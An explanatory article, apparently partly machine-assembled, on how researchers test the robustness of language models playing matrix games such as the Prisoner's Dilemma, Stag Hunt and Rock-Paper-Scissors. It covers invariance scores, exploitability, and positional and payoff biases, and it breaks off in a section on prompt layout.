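# Testing the robustness of language-model players in strategic games

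## Games, payoffs and how a language model plays

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This ability lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Since about 2023, researchers have also had such models play games against one another, against simple programs and against people. Most are small games from economics, with two or three actions and a score, while others involve haggling over a price. A model that scores well in one test may do worse in the next if the opponent behaves differently, the developer has trained the model on different data, or the tester describes the same game in other words. Robustness is, roughly, a player's ability to keep playing well despite such changes.

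Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, supplies the vocabulary for these tests and most of the yardsticks.

### Players, actions and payoffs

In a strategic setting, the result of a player's action depends on what other players do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives chess, elections, wage bargaining and the arms race as examples. To turn such a situation into a game, a theorist lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number of points or a sum of money. A strategy is a complete plan of play. In a one-round game it may be just an action, but in a longer game it must give an action for every course that play might take.

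In each of the three games below, two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs fit in a table, so *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls games of this type "matrix games". The payoffs used here come from *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026). In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the player who picks the row, and the second is for the player who picks the column.

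The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the usual story, two arrested partners are held in separate cells. Each can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

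If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff either way, so it is the dominant action, and the same holds for the column player. Two players who follow this reasoning get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player can reason this way knowing only their own payoffs, without predicting what the other will do.

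Most games have no dominant action, so a player needs a theory of how the opponent will play. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 4 to 6 by defecting.

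The Stag Hunt has different payoffs, which create a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best response to Stag is now Stag (6 against 4), and the best response to Hare is Hare (2 against 1). Both matching pairs are equilibria, so the theory alone is not enough to choose between them. A player's best choice depends on how likely they think the other is to hunt stag. If that probability is *q*, Stag earns 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q* on average and Hare earns 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*. Stag is therefore better whenever *q* is above one third.

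Georgousis and colleagues call the Hare equilibrium "risk-dominant", but their payoffs don't fit the term. A risk-dominant choice is the one that earns more on average when a player treats the other's two actions as equally likely. At those odds, Stag earns 3.5 and Hare earns 3. Hare is safer only in that its worst payoff is 2, compared with 1 for Stag. Assuming even odds therefore would not justify a model's choice of Hare in this version of the game.

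### Mixed strategies

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of single actions is an equilibrium here, because at least one player would always gain by switching. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third.

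Every reply to an even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors averages zero, but an opponent can gain from an uneven mix. If a player chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays Paper wins against Rock, ties against Paper and loses to Scissors, for an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ point a round. That quarter point is the player's exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent wins above the value of the game, which is zero here.

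A player must choose unpredictably from one round to the next, as well as use each action a third of the time. A player who repeats Rock, Paper, Scissors in order has the right frequencies, but an opponent who notices the cycle wins every round from then on. Against a weak opponent, other strategies can score higher than the even mix. The even mix averages zero against someone who always plays Rock, while Paper would win every time.

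### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, the players use the same payoff table for many rounds, see each result before the next round and add up their points. Georgousis and colleagues use 16 rounds for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each player earns 64 points if both always cooperate and 32 if both always defect.

Players can now reward and punish each other. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects in all 16 rounds gets 6 points once and 2 points fifteen times, for a total of 36. Cooperating in every round earns 64, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 66. So although defection dominates in a single round, always defecting is a poor reply to tit-for-tat over 16 rounds. But against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to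 defect every time.

Whether players should cooperate depends largely on whether they know when the game will end. If both know that round 16 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Cooperating in round 15 then can't earn a reward either, because both players will defect in round 16 regardless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in theory both should defect throughout. This argument doesn't work when there is no known last round. If two players each cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, and another round follows with probability *p*, continued cooperation has an expected total payoff of 4/(1 − *p*), while defecting now has one of 6 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). The first is at least as large when *p* is at least one half, so neither player then gains by being the first to defect.

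Many other patterns of play can also be equilibria of an open-ended game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "folk theorem", which says that if players care enough about the future, almost any arrangement can be an equilibrium if it gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold them to. A tester therefore cannot simply mark cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a mistake. In the rules they print for their models, Georgousis and colleagues mention rounds but never give the number, which puts their game closer to the open-ended case, even though the experimenters knew it would stop after 16.

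### How a language model becomes a player

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so something else has to run the game. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that writes the prompts and processes the answers. In a game, the harness also enforces the rules and keeps score.

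A game begins with a system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before anything else. Georgousis and colleagues' prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the two moves, the points for each of the four combinations, the format for a reply and the goal, which is to maximize points. The program that runs the game fills in the names of the moves and the point values, so the researchers can change either without changing the rest of the prompt. In game theory, a human player's payoffs represent what that person wants, but a language model's payoffs are whatever the prompt sets as its goal. When a model shares although it could take more, the reason may be a mistake about the game or some other aim that the model picked up in training.

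Next the harness adds a record of past rounds and a request for a move. An invented prompt for the third round of a Prisoner's Dilemma might read:

> You are playing a game over several rounds. In each round you and another player choose X or Y at the same time. If you both choose X, you get 4 points each. If you both choose Y, you get 2 points each. If one of you chooses Y and the other X, the one who chose Y gets 6 points and the other gets 1. Try to earn as many points as you can. In round 1 you chose X and the other player chose X. In round 2 you chose X and the other player chose Y. Choose your move for round 3. Answer with one letter.

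The model has 5 points at this stage and its opponent has 10. If the model replies with Y, the harness finds the letter and only then gets the opponent's move. The opponent here is scripted, meaning that it follows a fixed written rule. It alternates between X and Y, so this round it plays X. The model gets 6 points and the opponent 1, which leaves them level at 11. The harness adds the round to the record and sends the whole text again with a request for round 4. The model keeps no memory between requests, so it can learn about its opponent during the match only from that record.

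Some replies do not give one clear move. A model may answer that X would be nice but Y is safer, or offer a paragraph of advice that names no move. Georgousis and colleagues search each reply for a valid move, ask again until the reply contains exactly one, and count invalid replies towards a failure rate. A tester could instead take the last move mentioned, or score the round as a loss. The choice affects the results, because a harness that deducts points for bad formatting will make a competent but untidy player look like a poor strategist.

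A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different moves on different runs, which is one reason for playing each match several times. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If a model gives X a probability of 80% and Y 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7, the value Georgousis and colleagues use, raises X to about 88%. Near zero, the model would choose X practically every time. A tester can therefore shift a model's mix of actions in Rock-Paper-Scissors by changing the temperature, without changing the game.

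The other setting is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then produces its move from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the move. The reasoning also takes up output tokens, and Georgousis and colleagues report a limit of 50, perhaps 40 words, which would leave little room for working through a payoff table.

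### Where a player's habits come from

A model goes through several stages of training before it plays its first match. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a collection of text, which for recent models contains trillions of tokens. This text normally includes textbooks and articles about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may know the standard answer to a famous game without being able to work it out. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions or, for a player, records of past games.

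In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish rewards based on human preferences from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code runs. A program can also easily check points in a game, and a developer can let a model earn them in self-play, where it plays against copies of itself. All of this training changes the model's internal numbers, whereas playing a match against an opponent normally does not.

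### What a tester can vary

A tester can change the opponent, the training data or the prompt. The opponent may be a script, another language model, an adversary trained to beat this particular player, or a persona told to beg or insult. Changing the training data takes more resources because it means retraining the model. Outsiders who can't do that have to compare finished models whose training they only partly know.

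Changing the prompt is the easiest test to run, but the tester has to know whether the change alters the game. New names for the moves, a new story or a different order of the rules can leave every action and payoff the same. A sound player should then behave as before, and the tester can score how closely it does so on a robustness scale from 0 to 1. If the tester replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with those of the Stag Hunt, the game itself has changed, and a player that behaves as before may have failed to notice.

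## What it means for a player to be robust

Researchers use "robust" to mean different things, so four properties need separate names. Competence is playing well in a single test, by choosing a best response or earning a high payoff. Invariance is playing the same way when only the game's wording changes. Sensitivity is changing play when a change in payoffs alters the best response. Low exploitability is losing little even to the opponent best able to exploit the player.

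### Having one property without the others

A program that always defects is invariant because it ignores the prompt. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma it is also competent, since defecting is the dominant strategy. But it has no sensitivity to the payoffs. If they change to those of the Stag Hunt and the partner hunts stag, the program still hunts hare and gets 4 points instead of 6.

A player with low exploitability can also get poor results. One that picks Rock, Paper and Scissors at random with equal chances breaks even on average against every opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from two programming contests of the early 2000s, which play matches of 1,000 rounds. The random player averaged 0.00 points a match against them, while Greenberg,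 the winner of the second contest, averaged 288 by predicting its opponents' moves. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 201 points in the same test, but it lost about 46 points a match to the program that did best against it.

A player can also lose by reacting strongly to payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six recent models a version of matching pennies. One player picks Top or Bottom, and the other picks Left or Right. The first player wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the second wants to avoid a match. In the basic version, each player gets $20 for the outcome they want and $10 otherwise. Foster then raised the first player's prize for Top and Left to as much as $80.

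In equilibrium the first player still chooses Top exactly half the time, even though the larger prize makes it look attractive, because any other mix would give the second player a better reply. The second player also knows about the prize and avoids Left, choosing it one time in eight instead of one in two. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in at least 95% of replies at the largest prize. An opponent who always answers Right would then earn almost $20 a game, compared with $15 in equilibrium, and the model would earn little more than $10, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

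Rewording the prompts would not have exposed this weakness. Foster presented each game in 12 ways, varying the letters for the actions and their order. With the prize raised, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash played almost identically across all 12. In the basic version, where neither action has an advantage, the same models nearly always picked whichever action came first in the prompt. The open model Gemma 4 did so as first player in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4's pooled choices were half Top and half Bottom, which matches the equilibrium, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move. Wording may therefore affect a model's play under one set of payoffs and not under another, and averaging over wordings can hide the difference.

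A player that responds to changes in the payoffs is not necessarily robust, because some changes should have no effect. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, for example, leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and had five commercial models play against copies of themselves. Between the least and most cooperative scales, the cooperation rate rose by 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 64 for Grok 4.20, from 27% of decisions to 91%. Some gap would appear by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times for comparison. For each of the five models, a gap as large as the real one was very rare in the shuffled data. A tester who saw only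 that Grok's play changed with the payoffs might have mistaken this for strategic sensitivity.

### Scoring invariance

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) proposes a robustness score that measures invariance across payoff-equivalent prompts, which reword a game without changing it. Each action in the original game must correspond to one action in the reworded game, and every combination of actions must give each player the same payoff in both. This definition excludes multiplying all payoffs by ten, although a sound player should ignore that change too.

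The tester puts each prompt to the model many times, at the same temperature and with the same other settings, and records how often it takes each action. The next step is to measure how far apart the resulting distributions are. For two distributions *p* and *q*, let *m* be their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from *m*, written *K*(*p*, *m*), is the sum over all actions of *p* log(*p*/*m*). The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two such terms:

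*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ *K*(*p*, *m*) + ½ *K*(*q*, *m*)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they have no action in common. The robustness score for a game is

*R* = 1 − (largest *D* between any two prompts) / log 2

A score of 1 means that the model's action frequencies were the same under every prompt, and 0 means that at least one pair of prompts produced no actions in common. Because the formula uses the most different pair, adding a prompt can lower the score but never raise it. Scores from tests with different numbers of prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

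Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues apply the score to cooperation rates from an experiment that Lorè and Heydari published in 2024. They compare two stories, a business meeting and a conversation between friends. These are the rates for two of the three models:

| Share of replies that cooperate | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.087 | 0.323 | 0.000 | 0.987 |
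| Snowdrift | 0.130 | 0.340 | 0.000 | 0.990 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.167 | 0.337 | 0.817 | 0.997 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 0.190 | 0.433 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Snowdrift the best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does. In Prisoner's Delight cooperation is dominant.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperates with probability 0 in the business story and 0.987 in the friends story, so the average distribution is 0.493 for cooperating and 0.507 for defecting. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 equals 1, so the final division by log 2 has no effect. GPT-4 always defects in the business story, so that distribution's divergence from the average is log(1/0.507), or 0.98. For the friends story, the divergence is 0.987 log(0.987/0.493) + 0.013 log(0.013/0.507), or 0.92. The mean of the two is 0.95, and subtracting this from 1 gives a score of about 0.05.

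For GPT-3.5, the average cooperation rate is 0.205. The two divergences are 0.075 and 0.055, their mean is 0.065, and the score is about 0.93. This looks close to perfect even though GPT-3.5 cooperated almost four times as often in one story as in the other. For small differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so moderate shifts lower the score only slightly. A model that cooperated in 40% of replies under one prompt and 60% under another would score 0.97. A tester should therefore report the change in action rates alongside the score.

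The higher score also doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better player. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating always pays more (10 points against 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 against 2 if not), but GPT-3.5 mostly defected in both stories, for a score of about 0.95. GPT-4 cooperated every time. Reading down the business columns gives a rough test of sensitivity to payoffs. GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% in the game where defection is dominant to 100% in the game where cooperation is dominant, while GPT-3.5's rose only from 9% to 19%. Part of GPT-3.5's high score comes from its tendency to defect whatever the payoffs are. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also treat the score as a measure of reliability, not a ranking of strategic skill.

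A low score may not be a fault in every game either. The friends story could give a player reason to expect cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list, Stag is the better choice whenever the other player picks it with a probability above one sixth. Expecting cooperation doesn't justify GPT-4's change in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Snowdrift, expecting a friend to cooperate is a reason to defect, but GPT-4 went from never cooperating to cooperating in 99% of replies. Perhaps the story changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve. Han and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own test, noting that theory predicts unchanged play only if the stated payoffs are everything the player cares about.

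*Same Game, Different Story* is more useful for its definition of robustness than for its evidence. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models. They read cooperation rates off published charts, converted them to approximate counts out of 300 and kept only two of the original five stories. The models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all from 2023 or earlier. To test whether their conclusion would hold if the effects were smaller, they also multiplied every shortfall from a perfect score by 0.7, which gave a headline score of 0.783 across the three models and four games. Without this adjustment, the shortfall would be 0.31 instead of 0.217, and the score would be about 0.69. The adjustment is cautious as a test of whether stories affect play, but it makes the models look more robust than the rates imply. The interval of 0.774 to 0.790 around the headline score accounts for sampling error in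 the reconstructed counts but not for any error in reading the charts.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) test how well a model's behavior under some wordings of a task predicts its behavior under a new one. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven one-round economic tasks and varied the payoffs within each version. Using some of the versions, they fitted a simple equation that predicts the model's action from the payoffs. They then applied it to a held-out version and compared it with an equation fitted directly to that version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the two averaged 0.35 across four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-70B. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries but 0.53 for the Dictator and Trust games, which involve sharing money with someone or relying on them to return it. For the reasoning model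 DeepSeek-R1, the gap was at most 0.13 in the three tasks where they tried it.

Dong and colleagues prove that a player must pass this test if its choices are always best for a goal that depends only on the payoffs, as long as there is a single best way to choose. But a player can also pass without choosing this way. A program that always defects would pass perfectly, because an equation that predicts defection is right under every wording. So neither measure can replace a test in which the best response changes.

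### Exploitability in two-player zero-sum games

The value of a two-player zero-sum game is what a player gets on average when both sides play equilibrium strategies, and a player's exploitability is the most an opponent can win on average beyond the opponent's own value. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the value is zero for both sides. If a player uses Rock, Paper and Scissors with frequencies *r*, *p* and *s*, the opponent wins an average of *r* − *s* per round by always playing Paper, *p* − *r* by always playing Scissors and *s* − *p* by always playing Rock. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers, and it is zero only when the frequencies are equal. A player who uses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of a quarter point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper, or 250 points over one of Lanctot and colleagues'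 matches.

Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. *Student of Games* (2021) defines the exploitability of a pair of strategies as the average of what a best response earns against each. Another common measure, NashConv, adds the two amounts. If both players use the uneven mix above, the first measure gives ¼ and the second gives ½.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) compares two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one very clever line of play and one that always resigns. A best-responding opponent beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable, even though only the first plays chess well. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

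### Why an adversary's winnings are only a lower bound

Finding the best response is easy when a player chooses each move with a fixed frequency. But a language model can respond to the whole record of the match. Before the last round of a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma there are 4<sup>15</sup> possible records, over a billion, and to find the best response the tester would need to know what the model does after each one. Testers instead train an adversary, or try a set of ready-made opponents, and report the most that any of them won. The best possible opponent would win at least that much and perhaps far more.

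In small games, and against very simple strategies, researchers can calculate the most an adversary could win and see how much a given adversary missed. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network against a player that moves at random in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the card game, and it found about 86% of the possible winnings. In a version of two-player poker with a limited choice of bets, a similar adversary found 69% of the possible winnings against an opponent that always calls, while an older method built on poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player that moves at random in the same game, the trained adversary found 99% and the older method 65%. Using either method alone would have made one of these players look more robust than it was.

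Ready-made opponents tend to expose less of a player's weakness than adversaries trained against that player. In Lanctot and colleagues' test, the best of the 43 ready-made programs won on average 75% as much as the trained adversaries could, and those adversaries may have missed some weaknesses too.

A player can beat strong opponents and still have a weakness that others can exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. In a small two-player version, Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but an adversary trained against Solly beat it in 56% of hands. In the three-player game, the researchers also tried a larger adversary, which found no further weakness. That makes a big undiscovered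 weakness less likely, but they still describe their figure as a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is.

Noise can make a player look more exploitable than it is. Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9.31 points a match for the uniform player, whose true exploitability is zero, in part because the highest of many noisy averages tends to exceed its true value. Foster avoided this problem by randomly splitting each model's replies in half, using one half to choose the opponent's best response and the other to measure what that response earned. Even when the models could use a random-number generator, opponents earned between 4% and 14% more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

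### Games with shared interests or more players

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the player's. In a general-sum game, where the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant, an opponent who maximizes its own payoff may not minimize the player's. For example, the best response to tit-for-tat in a long Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate at least until the end, which is good for both sides. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model, trained to maximize its own reward in a negotiation game against GPT-OSS-120B, learned to profit at the larger model's expense. The same kind of training taught it to cooperate when its opponent was an agent trained to reciprocate, as tit-for-tat does.

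Robustness can also be measured by a player's worst case, the lowest score it could get against any opponent. In Georgousis and colleagues' 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting guarantees at least 32 points, the most any strategy can guarantee. Tit-for-tat can fall to 31, because it cooperates in the first round even if its opponent always defects. But against a tit-for-tat player, always defecting earns only 36 points, while playing tit-for-tat earns 64. In a game that rewards cooperation, a player that aims only to be safe gives up many points for a slightly higher guaranteed score.

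Another approach applies the same formula to general-sum games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability as the average, across players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. This is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, two cooperators get 4 points each and could each gain 2 by defecting, so their exploitability is 2. Two defectors get 2 points each and could gain nothing, so theirs is 0. The measure correctly identifies the equilibrium, but it gives the better score to the defectors, who earn half as many points as the cooperators. It also describes a combination of strategies, so it cannot by itself show whether one of the players is robust.

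An equilibrium strategy offers less protection outside two-player zero-sum games because strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. *Student of Games* notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, any such combination is still an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a player following the Stag equilibrium against an opponent following the Hare equilibrium gets 1 point, the worst payoff in the table.

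With three players, this can happen even when the payoffs sum to zero. Suppose three players each say Heads or Tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three always say Heads, nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. But if a player who learned to say Heads in such a group joins two players who always say Tails, it loses 2 points every round, although neither of them is trying to exploit anyone. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) found a similar problem in players trained by self-play. In a game with several equilibria, the starting point of training could determine which one a player learned, and none of the self-play methods tested could reliably secure an equal share of the payoffs in the worst case.

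*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) suggests measuring a strategy's vulnerability in multiplayer games, meaning how much less it earns against the worst group of opponents from a chosen set than it earned in training. The set may contain every possible strategy, or only strategies that other players could have learned through self-play. A narrower set usually gives a lower vulnerability, so a tester who reports a low figure has to say which opponents the set includes.

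## Prompts that change the wording but not the game

Writing a prompt for a game involves many choices that don't affect the payoffs: which action to mention first, what to call the actions, whether to add a story, how to lay out the text, which language to use and who the model should pretend to be. A player who cares only about points should act the same way regardless of these choices. Most of the detailed evidence on whether language models do so comes from 2023 and 2024 models, although tests of order, wording and identity now include some newer models.

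### The order and names of the actions

In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B one-round versions of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their prompts left out the names of the games and called the actions A and B. In the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 5 points each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

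The researchers varied which letter came first, which letter stood for cooperation, whether the prompt told the model to prioritize its own gain or the common gain, and which of these goals the prompt gave to the other player. This makes 16 configurations of each game. They ran each one 100 times, both with a request for only an answer and with chain-of-thought prompting. These are the shares of replies that chose A in the Stag Hunt:

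| Model | No reasoning, A first | No reasoning, B first | Reasoning, A first | Reasoning, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.5% | 45.6% | 36.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 73.9% | 26.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

Herr and colleagues define positional bias as a change in how often a model picks a label when only the order of the labels changes. A means Stag in half of the prompts behind each percentage and Hare in the other half, so a player that ignored the order would choose A equally often whichever letter came first. Without reasoning, GPT-4o chose A 25.0% of the time when A came first and 73.9% when B did, so it usually picked the second action. GPT-3.5 tended to pick the first action and never chose A when B came first.

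A model can also prefer a letter wherever it appears. In Stag Hunt, GPT-4o had a strong preference for position but almost none for the letter, choosing A in about half of its replies averaged over both orders. GPT-3.5 favoured B, choosing A in only a third. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo favoured B in both orders, choosing it 75.0% of the time when A came first and 84.8% when B came first, although Herr and colleagues describe this model as favouring the second position.

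To check whether such differences could be due to chance, they used the Fisher exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if order and choice were unrelated. Every model had at least one statistically significant bias, both with and without reasoning. But the tests probably overstate the certainty. Many of the shares without reasoning are almost exactly 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Since each share pools eight prompts, this suggests that a model usually gave the same answer all 100 times it received a given prompt. The repetitions confirm that order mattered for those prompts, but they provide little evidence about others. GPT-4o's shares are equivalent to choosing A in about two of the eight prompts in one order and six in the other. If each prompt counted once, the same test would give a probability of about 13% for a difference at least that large.

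Newer models still react to order, at least when the payoffs give them no reason to prefer either action, as in the basic version of Foster's game. The older models' order effects are more worrying because they appeared in games where the payoffs mattered.

Order effects can also distort comparisons with people. Herr and colleagues reused the instructions from an earlier experiment in which people played a Stag Hunt with Hare labelled A and Stag labelled B. People chose Stag 62% of the time under time pressure and 52.5% without it. With the same labels, GPT-4o chose Stag in 97.5% of games. This may not reflect a preference for cooperation, because when the researchers swapped the labels, GPT-4o still chose B 87.65% of the time, although B now meant Hare.

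### Goals, payoffs and the cost of bias

One of two more biases that Herr and colleagues define is behavioural bias, a change in how often a model picks a label when the prompt changes the players' goals. A new goal should often change a player's action, but it should not change how often the player picks each letter, because each letter stands for cooperation equally often. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose A in 72.5% of Stag Hunt replies when told to prioritize the common gain and in 17.0% when told to prioritize its own, so it seems to have associated the goal with a letter.

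Payoff bias is the tendency to choose the action with the highest possible payoff, for the player or for both players together, without weighing how likely the other player is to make the move that payoff depends on. It was strong in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Without reasoning, GPT-4o cooperated in 75.6% of Stag Hunt replies and 72.2% of Prisoner's Dilemma replies. Herr and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken this attraction to high joint payoffs for a cooperative character. Unlike the other two biases, payoff bias can affect a perfectly invariant player.

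A model can also avoid payoff bias by ignoring the payoffs, and the published shares imply that Llama-3-8B did this when it answered without reasoning. It chose A in practically every reply when A came first or when the prompt told it to prioritize its own gain. When B came first, it chose A half the time, so it must have chosen B whenever its goal was the common gain. Its answer therefore depended on its own goal and the order of the options, and the points and the other player's goal made no difference in either game.

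To measure how much these biases reduced accuracy, the researchers decided which action was correct for each combination of goals. They then compared prompts in which a model's bias favoured the correct action with prompts in which it favoured the wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 34 percentage points lower on the second kind of prompt in both games. The drop for GPT-3.5 was 32 points in the Stag Hunt and 28 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 25 and 16 for GPT-4-Turbo and 28 and 24 for Llama-3-8B.

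These drops depend on a questionable answer key. According to the key, a player who prioritizes the common gain should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other player is selfish. But if the other player defects, cooperating gives the pair 3 points in total and defecting gives it 2. In the Stag Hunt, the same player should hunt hare under the key, although both actions give the pair 4 points if the other player hunts hare. So in each game, the key counts a defensible answer as wrong for one of the four combinations of goals. The shares in the table above do not depend on the key, and the right action does not depend on which letter comes first, however the goals are read.

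Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it reduced GPT-3.5's drop from 36.9 points to 19.4 and Llama-3-8B's from 33.3 to 14.0, but GPT-4o's only from 36.2 to 31.3. GPT-4-Turbo's drop rose from 4.8 points to 27.8. Herr and colleagues report that reasoning increased the effect of bias in this model by 247%, but that figure is the average of a 15% increase in the Stag Hunt and a 479% increase in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the starting value was very small.

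Their sample answers show how reasoning can support a biased choice. In one Stag Hunt prompt, B meant Hare, and GPT-4-Turbo chose B because Hare guaranteed at least 2 points. In another, B meant Stag, and the model again chose B, calling it the "safer" option even though it had just written that the worst outcome was 0 points.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, also found that chain-of-thought prompting does not help every model. They tested 22 models on 13 games. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering without being asked. Explicitly asking the others to reason helped mainly those with limited strategic ability and could distract the more capable ones.

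### Layout and the name of the game

Herr and colleagues tested layout only on GPT-4o, with 20 runs per configuration instead of 100. One version listed the rules in bullet points, another expressed them as a Python function, and a third kept the original prose but added the name of the game.

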